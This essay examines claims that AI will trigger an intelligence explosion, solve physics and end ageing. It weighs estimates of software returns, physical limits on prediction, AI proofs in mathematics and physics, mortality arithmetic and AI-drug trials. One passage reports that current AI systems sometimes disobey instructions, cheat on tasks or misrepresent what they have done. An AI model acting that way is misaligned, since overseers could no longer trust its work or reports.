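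The doublings in the explosive case can't continue indefinitely. The hundredth would take less than six minutes and leave the software about 10^30 times as good as at the start. A program needs a minimum number of steps to do a job, and a chip can carry out only so many steps a second, so there is a limit to what better software can do on the same hardware. As the software approaches that limit, r must fall below 1. Chan and colleagues accept this and say that nobody knows how far away the limit is. If the process stopped after ten doublings, the software would still be about a thousand times as good as at the start.

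That thousandfold gain would not necessarily make a machine more intelligent. In most of these models, the gain is in efficiency, so a doubling lets a company run twice as many copies of the same system. Ho and Whitfill (2025) point out in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that infinitely many copies of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, would arguably have little effect on the world.

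### Estimates of r

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill of the research group Epoch AI estimated r for computer vision, for language models and for reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error. They used the number of published papers as a stand-in for research effort and compared its growth with the growth in software efficiency. Their central estimates run from 1.2 to 1.9. The 90 per cent range for language models is 1.1 to 3.2, but the ranges for the other two fields extend below 1 (0.7 to 2.1 and 0.4 to 2.7), so the process could quite possibly fizzle out in both.

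Other estimates are also inconclusive. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) cites a figure of 0.83 for computer chess, with a standard error of 0.15, from a 2024 study by Erdil and colleagues. *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation could affect the economy, uses the same study's figure of about 1.25 for software in several fields.

Chan and colleagues averaged Ho and Whitfill's central estimates and put the results into a slightly richer model that allows for the effect of many researchers working at once. They assumed that AI does all the research and that the first doubling takes 4.5 months. Under these assumptions, each later doubling takes about 76 per cent as long as the one before, and after about 17 months progress is ten times faster than today. Less than two months later, the model's rate of progress becomes infinite, which is a reason not to trust its later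 stages.

The speed-up is fast partly because the averages imply that doubling the number of researchers multiplies their output by about 2.6. Economists normally expect output to less than double, because researchers duplicate each other's work. If output exactly doubled and r stayed the same, the tenfold speed-up would take nearly two years.

The data have other problems. Paper counts for one field leave out ideas from another. For example, language models rely on residual connections, a technique that draws heavily on work in computer vision. Computing power also grew rapidly during the years in the data, so the estimates may attribute gains to better software that came from bigger computers. But most estimates leave out improvements that developers make after the main training run, so the true r could be higher.

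Ho and Whitfill also tried a method that doesn't rely on papers. They compared the growth in OpenAI's computing spending and staff numbers since late 2022 with the growth in software efficiency. They estimated r at about 0.96, almost exactly on the line between an explosion and a slowdown.

### Computing power, slow experiments and human tasks

Chan and colleagues estimate that if AI models reached expert level at today's running costs, OpenAI would have enough computing power to run the equivalent of about 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten. But these researchers would all need chips for their experiments, and the number of chips would grow much more slowly.

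Computing takes about two thirds of research spending at a leading laboratory. If it contributes to research in the same proportion, and only the number of researchers grows, Ho and Whitfill calculate that their estimates of r must be divided by three, which puts all of them below 1.

Whether that correction is right depends on how well extra thinking can replace extra experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, express this as a number called the elasticity of substitution. Above 1, a laboratory can make up for a shortage of chips with more thinking, and an explosion from software alone looks possible. Below 1, the shortage of experiments eventually limits progress. An explosion would then require better software to make new ideas so much easier to find that a fixed number of human researchers could have set it off without AI.

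The evidence doesn't yet show whether the value is above or below 1. Chan and colleagues report that the limited data rule out a software explosion if useful experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Researchers may be able to learn enough from small experiments instead, but Josephson (2025) gives a reason to doubt this. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, his team at the University of Chicago found that the algorithmic improvements that help most at large scale also take the most computing power to find and test.

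A good researcher can save some of that computing power by running fewer useless experiments. *TastyBench*, a project to measure this skill in language models, calls it "research taste" and treats it as a multiplier on computing power. But there must be some limit to how much taste can save. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson works through a formula in which even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress only about thirtyfold. Under that formula, progress could not accelerate without limit, but a laboratory moving thirty times faster would still make a year's progress in about 12 days.

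Even a laboratory with plenty of chips has to wait for results, and training a leading model can take three months or more. Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that the usual equations treat improvement as continuous, although an AI system can't help build its successor until the system itself is finished. He calls the length of one cycle the generation time. He proves that capability can reach infinity by a particular date only if infinitely many cycles fit in before then, so the generation time has to shrink towards zero. If every cycle takes at least a day, capability can't be infinite at any date, however large the gains.

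Growth could still be extremely fast. Suppose a system with capability A adds A² in each three-month cycle. From a starting point of 1, capability rises to 2, 6, 42 and 1,806, and passes three million after 15 months. If the system improved continuously at the same rate, its capability would reach infinity after three months. Ord thinks very fast growth without an infinity is the normal outcome once a mathematical model includes the wait between improvements. Companies may be able to shorten the wait by repeatedly improving one AI model after its main training, but it is unclear how far they can take this.

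The third constraint is work that machines can't yet do. Thorstad explains that if a company could do nine tenths of a process instantly but had to do the rest at the old speed, the whole process would be only ten times faster. Davidson and colleagues (2026) found that sufficiently fast automation of both software and hardware research could in principle overcome such bottlenecks. Chan and colleagues, who cite that result, admit that they have no data on which tasks will remain hard to automate.

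### What AI does in AI research now

According to Anthropic figures that Chan and colleagues cite, AI's share of the company's approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80 per cent in May 2026. A stricter measure, the share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision, rose from 1 per cent to 26 per cent between March and August 2026. Anthropic was measuring itself, but the rise is too large to dismiss as noise.

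If the 26 per cent represented a share of researchers' time, and AI did that part instantly, the remaining 74 per cent would still take as long as before, so research as a whole would be about 1.35 times as fast. The true effect could be larger, since AI also speeds up work that people supervise closely and lets researchers try things that nobody would have had time for.

Chan and colleagues also collect evidence on how well AI does AI research. The best systems now complete research tasks that take human experts hours or days. In 2023, they could complete only tasks that took seconds. In some situations, they are better than human experts at predicting which research ideas will work. That skill could ease the computing bottleneck, because a laboratory that drops bad ideas early needs fewer chips for its experiments.

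AI systems working on their own have also found better solutions to a problem in AI safety research than human experts did. In an early trial of automating the whole research process, a system thought up ideas, ran experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review for a workshop at a leading machine-learning conference. Workshops can be somewhat less strict than the main conference. One accepted paper shows that a machine can complete every step, but it doesn't show that a machine can do so reliably.

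AI does less well when the quality of an idea is a matter of judgement. In *TASTE* (2026), Baig, Joren and Benton asked models to choose the better of two AI safety research proposals, using 92 pairs on which experienced researchers had strong opinions. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing and an estimated 77 per cent for a human researcher. Agreement with experts is an imperfect test, since a model with better judgement than the experts would also disagree with them. Still, 60 per cent is low for a system that would have to decide which projects are worth doing.

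Other weaknesses would matter more if nobody were checking the work. According to Chan and colleagues, today's systems sometimes disobey instructions, cheat on tasks or misrepresent what they have done, and people still have to step in when a system can't finish a job. OpenAI's GPT-6 fails some of the company's research debugging tasks, which experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. A system can also do well on benchmarks without making anyone more productive.

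Even so, AI is clearly speeding up AI research, most of all where a person has set the problem and a computer can check the answer. The measurements don't show AI improving itself without people. Chan and colleagues, who think an explosion is a serious possibility, say the productivity gains have not reached the level needed to start one, though they believe newer systems are getting close. They cite Cunningham and colleagues (2026), who define this threshold as the point at which AI can keep accelerating its own progress with no growth in human labour or computing power. AI companies are still adding a great deal of both, so outsiders can't tell from faster progress alone whether the threshold is near. To estimate how near it is, researchers would need to know how the companies divide their spending between staff, experiments and running AI systems that do research. Chan and colleagues want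 governments to consider requiring companies to report this.

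## What it would mean to solve physics

Believers expect that if AI takes over AI research, it will soon take over the other sciences too, and several lab leaders talk about physics as a subject it could finish. In his September 2024 essay "The Intelligence Age", Altman listed "the discovery of all of physics" among the coming triumphs, along with fixing the climate and founding a space colony. PC Gamer's *OpenAI's CEO vision of humanity's AI powered glorious future* quoted the passage and joked that he had forgotten to mention the money. Altman also wrote that such triumphs would eventually become commonplace, which is odd because people could discover all of physics only once.

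Altman was more tentative in June 2025, when he wondered in *The Gentle Singularity* what people would have discovered by 2035 and wrote that "maybe we will go from solving high-energy physics one year" to starting to colonise space the next. In December 2026 he said that AI could produce 100 to 1,000 years of progress in one year of research, though EconoTimes' *Sam Altman Says AI Could Compress Scientific Progress* (2026) adds that he expects computing power and institutions to limit this.

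Musk and Hassabis describe an aim more than a forecast. When Musk launched xAI in 2023, he said its goal was to understand the true nature of the universe, and Hassabis has said for years that he wants AI to help him understand the nature of reality. Both could make progress toward that aim for the rest of their lives without "solving" physics.

Solving physics could mean any of four things:

- finding one consistent theory of the fundamental laws
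- confirming by experiment that the theory is true
- using the theory to predict how complicated things behave, such as storms and new materials
- building whatever the laws permit.

People who hear the promise to solve physics probably think of new machines, while physicists who talk about a "theory of everything" usually mean only the laws of physics. Physicists could find those laws and still fail to build the machines.

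### Finding a theory and confirming it

Modern physics rests on two theories. General relativity describes gravity as the curving of space and time, and quantum mechanics describes matter and the other three forces. Both have passed every test so far, but they conflict when combined. If physicists treat gravity like the other forces, their calculations give infinities at very short distances that the usual methods can't remove. A theory of quantum gravity would have to fix this. In string theory, the best-known candidate, tiny strings replace point-like particles. In its main rival, loop quantum gravity, space itself is made of small discrete pieces.

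Physicists expect the quantum effects of gravity to become strong at the Planck energy:

E = √(ħc⁵/G) ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁹ GeV

Here ħ sets the size of quantum effects, c is the speed of light and G is the strength of gravity. One GeV is roughly the energy contained in the mass of a proton. The Large Hadron Collider near Geneva, the most powerful particle accelerator, reaches about 1.4 × 10⁴ GeV, which is too low by a factor of nearly a quadrillion. With the same magnets, the ring's radius must grow in proportion to the energy. It would have to increase from 4.3 kilometres to about 400 light years, and a proton would take about 2,500 years to complete a lap.

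At energies people can reach, the quantum corrections to gravity are typically about the square of that shortfall, or one part in 10³⁰. Two theories could therefore predict the same result for every measurement anyone can make and still give different accounts of what space is. String theory also allows about 10⁵⁰⁰ possible universes, and nobody knows whether ours is among them.

Some rival theories are easier to tell apart. In 2017 two groups of physicists proposed an experiment that would put each of two tiny masses in two places at once, then check whether gravity alone links their quantum states. Such a link would count against theories in which space and time are not quantum. But it wouldn't help physicists choose between string theory and loop quantum gravity, because both camps expect it.

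Confirming a theory can take decades even when the necessary machine can be built. Physicists proposed the Higgs boson in 1964 and found it in 2012. A superintelligence might have designed the collider sooner, but somebody would still have had to build it.

### Why the laws don't give the predictions

Physicists already know the laws behind nearly everything in daily life. Paul Dirac, one of the founders of quantum mechanics, wrote in 1929 that the laws underlying all of chemistry were known and that the difficulty was in solving the equations. Since the 1970s, physicists have also had the equations for the force that holds atomic nuclei together, but solving them takes up 10 per cent of all open supercomputing resources in the United States, according to Physics Today's *Physics, AI, and the future of discovery*.

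Faster computers help with this, but Philip Anderson, a physicist who studied solids, thought there was a deeper difficulty. In "More Is Different", an article in *Science* in 1972, he accepted that everything obeys the fundamental laws but denied that anyone could therefore reconstruct the universe from them. One of his examples was the ammonia molecule, in which a nitrogen atom sits on one side of three hydrogen atoms. The nitrogen flips from side to side tens of billions of times a second, so on average the molecule is as symmetrical as the laws that govern it. A sugar molecule is much bigger and in practice never flips. Living things make sugars of only one handedness, although the relevant laws treat left and right alike. Someone who knew only the laws could work out that both kinds were possible, but would need to know some history to say which kind living things make.

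Anderson concluded that each level of complexity needs its own concepts and research. A believer can reply that a superintelligence would find those concepts far faster than people do, and nothing in Anderson's article rules that out.

In their 2015 *Nature* paper, "Undecidability of the Spectral Gap", Toby Cubitt, David Perez-Garcia and Michael Wolf proved that no general method can tell, from a complete description of how neighbouring particles interact, whether a material has a spectral gap. This limit applies no matter who is doing the calculating. The spectral gap is the difference in energy between a material's lowest state and the next one up. If a gap remains however large the material is, the material behaves very differently at low temperatures from one without a gap.

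"Undecidability of the Spectral Gap" proves that no general method can determine whether a material has a spectral gap, which is a gap between its lowest energy level and the next. For any computer program, the paper shows how to design a flat grid of particles whose gap depends on whether the program ever stops. Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can decide this for every program, so no procedure can decide the gap for every material either. The same limit would apply to a superintelligence, because it runs procedures too.

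The proof applies to infinitely large grids with very artificial interactions. A computer could in principle calculate the gap of any finite piece, and physicists have worked out the gap for many particular materials. But a material can seem to have a gap at every size anyone has tried and then lose it at a larger one. The proof shows that a complete set of laws wouldn't let someone answer every question about matter by calculation, but it doesn't show that any useful material is impossible to predict.

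Weather is a more practical example. Small errors in measuring today's weather grow until they ruin the forecast. If errors double every d days, a forecast that starts with an error e stays within a tolerable error E for

T = d × log₂(E/e)

days. With a doubling time of two days, making the first measurements a thousand times more accurate gains about 20 days, and gaining another 20 takes a further thousandfold improvement.

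The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that the problem is worse, because errors in small eddies grow faster than errors in large ones. Under a standard description of turbulence, each halving of the smallest eddy that forecasters can measure extends the forecast by only about 63 per cent as much as the previous halving. Even an infinite number of halvings would extend it by only 2.7 times the first gain. Lorenz estimated that the largest weather patterns could be predicted at most a little over two weeks ahead. Better software can correct mistakes in the forecasting model, but it can't recover wind speeds that nobody measured. Averages are much easier to predict, and we can safely say that Paris will be warmer next July than next January.

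### Building what the laws permit

The space elevator that Altman predicted is a cable along which vehicles could climb from the equator into orbit. It is a good example of something that the laws of physics seem to allow and nobody can build. The cable has to be thickest at the height of a geostationary satellite, about 36,000 kilometres up, where the tension is greatest. Its cross-section there must exceed its cross-section at the ground by a factor of

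exp(ρΦ/σ)

where ρ is the density of the material, σ is the stress it can bear, and Φ is about 4.8 × 10⁷ joules, the energy needed to raise one kilogram to that height, allowing for the Earth's rotation. For the strongest steel wire the factor is about 10³³, so a cable one millimetre across at the ground would have to be far wider than the Earth. For carbon nanotubes, tiny cylinders of carbon atoms, it could be less than four.

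Researchers have measured that kind of strength in individual nanotubes, but no one can make a nearly flawless cable tens of thousands of kilometres long. A theory of quantum gravity wouldn't help, because the cable's strength depends on the bonds between carbon atoms, which physicists have long understood. Perfect predictions wouldn't be enough either, since an engineer could calculate exactly how the cable would behave and still have no factory able to produce it.

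Engineers can also build things before anyone has the theory, just as they built steam engines before thermodynamics. So even if AI gives people nanobots and a space elevator, that won't show it has solved physics in any of the other senses.

### What AI has proved

AI has come closer to solving mathematics than any other science. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the million-dollar problems that the Clay Mathematics Institute set in 2000. The solution shows that the standard equations for flowing fluids can break down, with values reaching infinity in a finite time, but it does not improve weather forecasts. A mathematician quoted in Scientific American's *AI may have just solved a million-dollar math problem* compared the result to Deep Blue's victory over Kasparov.

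According to Huxiu's *数学刚被AI“攻陷”，物理学家会是下一批吗？* (2026), OpenAI released more than 700 AI-written mathematics papers on 6 October, covering over 300 significant open problems. Some mathematicians stayed up all night reading them, afraid that years of their research plans had become worthless. Hugo Duminil-Copin, a Fields medalist, said the papers had almost razed his field. On 20 November, a mathematician at Anthropic announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed.

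Mathematicians can write a proof in a language called Lean and have a computer check every step. These checks also let AI models learn from their own attempts. Huxiu compares Lean to a referee who never gets tired, and says this is why AI solved mathematics before physics.

OpenAI's work on Yang–Mills theory, in October 2026, lies on the border between the two subjects. Chen-Ning Yang and Robert Mills wrote down this type of theory in 1954, and the standard model of particle physics is built on it. Experiments have supported it for decades, but nobody had proved that its equations describe a mathematically consistent theory in four dimensions. OpenAI's model proved this for the theory without matter, in 1,147 pages. The Clay problem also asks for a proof that the lightest particles in the theory have mass. The model didn't prove that, and critics argued that the official rules exclude the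 weak form of existence it did prove.

OpenAI had asked a committee of physicists, chaired by the Nobel laureate David Gross, to examine the work. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) write in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that a computer settles whether such a proof is valid. The hard question for them was "whether the theorem proved is the one announced". OpenAI's original formal statement was slightly too weak to show that the theory was Yang–Mills theory, so the committee wrote stronger tests, which the submission passed. The committee also complained that the submission didn't properly credit the earlier work it relied on. Many physicists were unmoved, because results from particle accelerators had convinced them of the theory long before.

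### What AI has done in physics

In theoretical physics, AI is now extremely good at calculation. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished problems from specialists, each of which would typically take a world expert about a day. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of them at an average cost of under $3. At first it seemed to have done worse, but the specialists then found subtle errors in their own answers to the disputed problems. The one it missed was partly a play on words. Without web search it still solved 46, so it had apparently memorised much of the literature.

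Kagan-Kans (2026) reports in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* that Suvrat Raju, who helped organise the test, slept badly for a couple of nights after seeing the result. Andreas Karch, who had supplied one of the faulty answers, now gives Astra one of his old papers to check each day, and it nearly always finds something to correct. Huxiu is a little suspicious of this, because a model asked to find faults will usually find some.

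The problems in *TheoPhysEval* had clear questions and known methods, and the organisers had told specialists to keep their important results for publication. *FrontierPhysics* (2026) tested more of a physicist's work. Forty-two physicists turned their own research into 56 tasks, in which an AI system had to review the literature, plan the work, carry it out and write a paper. None of the 26 combinations of model and settings passed more than 46 of its 168 attempts, or about 27 per cent. The systems rarely failed because they lacked knowledge, and more often because their reasoning wasn't rigorous enough or they lacked an expert's intuition.

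The best results so far answer questions that people had already made precise. Francesco Zamponi and the Nobel laureate Giorgio Parisi had been stuck for ten years on a problem about jamming, the sudden change in which a disordered fluid goes rigid. Physics World's *AI model helps physics Nobel laureate out of a decade-old mathematical jam* describes how they solved it with help from Claude.

In November, Anthropic's *Claude solves two open problems in the physics of black holes* (2026) reported two more. Stephen Hawking and Don Page had found in 1983 that in a certain kind of imaginary universe, hot gas turns into a black hole above a critical temperature. Physicists can translate this change into a quantum theory without gravity, but to learn whether it is sudden or gradual in that theory, they needed a calculation that they had set out in 2003 and never finished. Several copies of Claude,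 working independently and checking each other, finished it and found that the change is sudden. The second problem was to find the greatest possible mass of the lightest black hole in a simplified universe with two dimensions of space. Claude found the exact limit by adapting a method from the study of how tightly spheres can pack together, and Lean confirmed the proof. Anthropic acknowledges that neither universe is ours.

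AI had not produced a major discovery about nature by early December 2026. Chandra and colleagues suggest this is because calculation comes late in research, after someone has chosen a good question and found an answerable version of it. In their experience, AI systems are poor at switching to an easier but equally interesting problem, and tend to propose questions about details that people find dull. They say this is only an impression and make no claim about future systems. Daniel Harlow, who works on quantum gravity at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told an interviewer that by the time he can start calculating, he may have done 95 per cent of the work.

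### A disputed theory of quantum gravity

*An algebraic quantization of gravity from the null cone* (Chandrasekaran, 2026), which appeared on 25 November 2026, proposed a quantum version of general relativity. It showed how hard it is to judge an AI-assisted theory. Venkatesa Chandrasekaran is a Stanford physicist who also works at OpenAI. He exchanged messages with GPT-6 Astra for months and credits it with several of the calculations and proofs. Altman shared the paper online.

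Chandrasekaran studies a "causal diamond", the region of space and time that a signal from one event can reach and from which a signal can reach a later event. He defines a kind of gravitational clock for the region and keeps only the quantum states in which the clock's reading stays below a limit. He argues that a finite number of independent states remain, and from this he derives the accepted formula for a black hole's entropy, which measures how many hidden states the black hole has.

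Four days later, Mogni (2026), in *Comment on "An algebraic quantization of gravity from the null cone"*, argued that Chandrasekaran had not established two essential steps. In a simplified version of the theory, the lowest possible clock reading keeps rising as the description becomes finer, until no states are left below the limit. Mogni leaves open whether the full theory avoids this. The argument that the number of states is finite also requires a sum to converge, which Chandrasekaran had not shown independently.

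Jonathan Oppenheim (2026) was blunter in *Has AI come for quantum gravity?*, writing that the paper "doesn't even come close" to a quantum theory of gravity. He has a competing theory, in which space and time stay classical, but his objections are specific. He proposes that any candidate should yield the right black-hole entropy by counting states, have the symmetry of general relativity, and reduce to general relativity at large scales. He thinks this one fails all three requirements. He also had a group of Claude models list 21 known obstacles to this approach and check the paper against them. They judged that it solved one minor obstacle, sidestepped seven, assumed away six and left seven unmentioned.

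Lean could check the theorems in such a paper if someone wrote them out formally, but not whether its assumptions are true of the world. Even a theory that passed all of Oppenheim's checks would only match what physicists already believe. Rival theories have to match the same things, so physicists would need a further test to choose between them.

### Altman's question to David Deutsch

Altman has proposed quantum gravity as a test of general intelligence. On 24 September 2025, he was on stage at the publisher Axel Springer in Berlin when his host surprised him with a video call from David Deutsch, a quantum computing pioneer who wrote one of Altman's favourite books (telecomlive, *‘Would that be enough to convince you’*). Deutsch argued that people show general intelligence through their own stories, above all by choosing what to care about, so no one can test for it as they would test software.

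Altman asked Deutsch whether it would be enough if a future GPT-8 solved quantum gravity and could explain how it did so and why it had chosen that problem. Deutsch agreed that it would. Windows Central (*OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says GPT-8 will be true AGI if it*) calls this a "definitive test" for AGI but objects that success in one field might not carry over to others. The Decoder (*Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your*) reports more cautiously that Deutsch would find it convincing evidence.

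Deutsch's answer depended on the machine's account of its motives as well as its solution. A correct theory from a machine that had simply followed instructions would not have met his condition, and a language model can easily write a plausible account of its motives afterwards, whether or not it is true. Altman also asked Deutsch to assume that GPT-8 "really did solve it". In practice, physicists would first have to confirm that the theory was correct, and for quantum gravity they may have no experiment that could do so.

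### Whether AI can find better experiments

Believers reply that AI will improve experiments as well as theories. A team led by Rana Adhikari at the California Institute of Technology has already used AI to design gravitational-wave detectors. Mark reports in *AI Designed a Physics Experiment So Bizarre* that some of the designs looked to the researchers like "alien things". Someone still has to pay for such a detector, build it and wait for distant black holes to collide. Altman's answer to the cost, in *The Gentle Singularity*, is robots that build more robots and run the whole supply chain. If that happened, experiments that physicists now reject as too expensive could become routine.

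But cheap labour would not make the Planck energy reachable. Physicists have accelerated particles through plasma, a hot gas of charged particles, at about 50 GeV per metre over short distances, far more than in ordinary accelerators. At that rate, a straight machine would still have to be about 26 light years long. AI might invent a better method, but the improvement would have to be enormous.

A more promising possibility is that AI will find an indirect test that nobody has thought of. In 1900 some leading scientists still doubted that atoms existed, and no instrument could show one. In 1905 Einstein calculated how far invisible molecules should push a small grain suspended in water, and within a few years Jean Perrin had confirmed his prediction with a microscope. Quantum gravity may also have a measurable consequence that people have overlooked, and a machine that could search thousands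 of theories for one would be very useful. The search can succeed only if the rival theories differ in a way that instruments can measure, and physicists don't yet know whether they do.

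## Ending ageing, uploading minds and merging with machines

People use "conquering death" to describe several goals that would each give something different to someone who wants to stay alive. Even if AI cured every known disease, people would still grow old, and if it stopped ageing too, they could still die in a car crash. Some believers hope to escape both ageing and accidental death by copying their minds into computers. A few would be content for machines to outlive humanity.

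Hassabis told CBS News in 2025 that the end of disease could be within reach in the next decade, because AI might cut the time needed to design a drug from years to months or even weeks.

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), Amodei predicted that powerful AI would fit the next 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10 years. He expected this to eliminate most cancer, prevent Alzheimer's disease and double the human lifespan to about 150. He thought people might then be able to live as long as they wanted, but said this may not be biologically possible. He repeated the forecast at Davos in January 2025. PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Sees AI-Powered Advances Doubling Human Lifespans* quotes him as saying that a doubling is "not at all crazy" if it would otherwise take a century and AI can do a century's work in a decade.

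Kurzweil expects "longevity escape velocity" by around 2032. Ynetnews explains this as the point when medicine adds at least one year of healthy life for every year that passes. But he told Jefferson Public Radio (2025), "I don't guarantee immortality". He often cites his own health as evidence of progress. In remarks collected in *Ray Kurzweil*, he credits a recent drug with lowering his cholesterol and describes the artificial pancreas that controls his diabetes, but these treat disease rather than slow ageing.

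### The arithmetic of living longer

In 1825 the British actuary Benjamin Gompertz found that an adult's risk of dying rises by a roughly constant percentage with each year of age. According to *Late-life mortality is underestimated because of data errors*, the risk doubles about every eight years, though the recorded rise slows after 80. *A unifying theory of aging and mortality* fits Gompertz's rule to American men in the 2010s:

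m = 0.000058 × exp(0.085 × age)

Here m is the yearly death rate. The doubling time is 0.693/0.085, or a little over eight years.

If doctors halved the risk of dying at every age, everyone would face the risk that someone eight years younger faces today, so people would live about eight years longer. Halving it again would add about another eight years.

Curing a single disease adds less to life expectancy. Cancer causes about a fifth of deaths in the United States. If it caused a fifth of deaths at every age, a complete cure would add only about 2.6 years, because most of the people it saved would be old and would soon die of something else.

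| What changes | Age by which half of people have died |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 81 |
| The risk halves at every age | 90 |
| The risk falls by nine tenths at every age | 109 |
| The risk climbs half as fast throughout life | 147 |
| The risk stays at 1 in 1,000 a year | about 690 |

To raise the typical age at death to 150 without slowing ageing, doctors would have to cut the risk of death at every age to about 1/340 of its present level. Halving the speed of ageing from birth would have almost the same effect. The doubling of lifespan that Amodei describes therefore depends on treating ageing itself.

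In the last row of the table, ageing stops altogether. The formula gives a man of 33 an annual risk of dying of 1 in 1,000. If that risk never rose, half the population would still be dead after ln 2/0.001 years, or about 690, and roughly one person in 22,000 would live to 10,000. *Should we treat aging as a disease?* quotes a writer who calls this "medical immortality". He explains that disease and age could not kill such people, but "plainly we can still be killed".

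By the same formula, medicine would reach escape velocity only if it cut the risk of death at every age by about 8 per cent every year, enough to cancel the increase that comes with each birthday. Amodei notes that cancer death rates have been falling by about 2 per cent a year.

Even then, a person's risk of dying would only stop rising. For an 80-year-old man, the formula gives a yearly risk of about 5 per cent. If it stayed there, he would have an even chance of living another 13 years, compared with 9 today. People who are already old would need treatments that made their bodies younger to lower their risk.

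De Grey (2004), in *Escape Velocity*, argued that the first anti-ageing treatments would only have to keep patients healthy long enough to receive better ones. But each improvement would have to arrive before the benefits of the last ran out.

### What the death records show

Life expectancy has never risen nearly that fast for long. In whichever country women lived longest at the time, their life expectancy rose by about three months a year for 160 years, a quarter of escape velocity. Progress has since slowed. *Potential and challenges for sustainable progress in human longevity* (Bonnet, Alliger and colleagues, 2026) covers 450 regions of Western Europe. In the 1990s, men there gained about 100 days of life expectancy a year and women about 72. By 2018–2019, the annual gains had fallen to 55 days for men and 35 for women.

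Jay Olshansky and colleagues (2024) concluded that radical life extension is implausible this century. They examined death rates from 1990 to 2019 in the United States, Hong Kong and eight of the countries where people live longest. *Have We Maxed Out on Life Expectancy Gains?* reports that, on average, a girl in these places has a 5.1 per cent chance of reaching 100 and a boy 1.8 per cent. Death rates at every age would have to fall by 9.5 per cent to raise male life expectancy from 82 to 83, and by 20.3 per cent to raise female life expectancy from 88 to 89. Gompertz's formula gives about 8 per cent for both, so the arithmetic above is if anything too optimistic, especially for women.

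Cohort studies, which follow people born in the same year, support the same conclusion. The Max Planck Society's *Cohort life expectancy is no longer rising as quickly* (2025) describes work on 23 rich countries by José Andrade and two colleagues. People born in each year between 1900 and 1938 could expect to live roughly five and a half months longer than those born the year before. Had that continued, people born in 1980 would live to 100 on average. The researchers used six forecasting methods, all of which showed the gains slowing by 37 to 52 per cent. They expect no group born between 1939 and 2000 to live to 100 on average.

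The early gains in life expectancy came mostly from saving children, and rich countries now have few child deaths left to prevent. A child who survives an infection may gain 70 years, while an 85-year-old who survives one may gain five. This weakens Amodei's argument that another doubling would be "on trend" because life expectancy rose from about 40 to 75 in the twentieth century. He acknowledges that the next doubling would need different treatments. If so, we can learn little from the last one about how hard the next would be.

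Bonnet and colleagues give some reason for optimism. In the regions where people live longest, life expectancy was still rising in the 2010s, by about two and a half months a year for men and one and a half for women. Much of the slowdown elsewhere came from deaths between the ages of 55 and 74, which rose in large parts of Germany and France. Better public health could prevent many of those deaths without any breakthrough. Still, even the men's gain is only about a fifth of what escape velocity requires.

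Believers reply that the records can't show what a treatment for ageing would do, because nobody has ever had one. Aubrey de Grey accepts Olshansky's data but complains that the paper gives no reason for calling breakthroughs "implausible". Olshansky and his colleagues themselves write that the limits they found "are not brick walls". In 2000 Olshansky made a bet with the biologist Steven Austad, who thinks that the first person to reach 150 has already been born. Austad says the new findings don't affect the bet, since both men had agreed that he could win only if somebody found a treatment for ageing.

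The two sides largely agree about the present state of medicine but disagree about whether a breakthrough is coming. Evidence on that has to come from laboratories and clinical trials.

### AI-designed drugs in human trials

AI has made it much faster to find a drug worth testing. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose both the target and the molecule for rentosertib, a pill for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and gets steadily worse. In Clinical Research News' *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug* (2026), the company's chief executive, Alex Zhavoronkov, says it can go from nothing to a drug candidate in 9 to 18 months, but after that it moves at the same speed as everyone else.

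The early results are promising but come from a small trial. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* reports that 71 patients took part in the 12-week trial, in which lung capacity rose by 98 millilitres on the highest dose and fell by 20 millilitres on a placebo. The quality-of-life data were "largely inconclusive", according to AJMC. Dosing in the final-stage trial, with about 320 patients, began in September 2026, and the organisers expect the main results in October 2029.

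By mid-November 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had not approved any AI-discovered drug. The closest to approval is zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill on which the FDA should decide in early 2027. Its developers combined machine learning with older physics-based simulation, and their head of research doesn't want to call it the first AI drug. Hassabis's company Isomorphic Labs had not begun human trials in February 2026, when Fortune (2026) reported that it hoped to start by the end of the year.

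AI-discovered drugs seem to pass Phase 1 trials, which mainly test safety, more often than other drugs. Bilodeau (2026), in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*, warns that the advantage may not last in later trials, and one AI-identified drug for the nerve disease ALS has failed at an early stage. According to FDA figures, about 70 per cent of all drugs pass Phase 1, 33 per cent of those pass Phase 2, and 25 to 30 per cent of those that remain pass Phase 3, so about 6 or 7 per cent pass all three. If every drug passed Phase 1, the overall rate would still be only 8 to 10 per cent, so AI has to get better at predicting which drugs will work in patients. IntuitionLabs' *AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials 2026* (2026) cites a count of 117 AI-enabled treatments that had entered human trials, of which only eight had completed Phase 2.

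Even if AI designed a drug in a week, doctors would still need years to test it, so Hassabis's timeline of a decade leaves room for only one or two rounds of trial and error. Amodei replies that trials are slow mainly because most drugs barely work. Researchers can quickly detect a large effect, and regulators approved the COVID vaccines in months.

That reply is less convincing for ageing. A drug that halved the speed of ageing in people aged 70 would be a spectacular success, but by Gompertz's formula it would reduce the share who died within five years only from 13.0 to 11.7 per cent. A trial would need about 20,000 people to have a good chance of detecting that difference.

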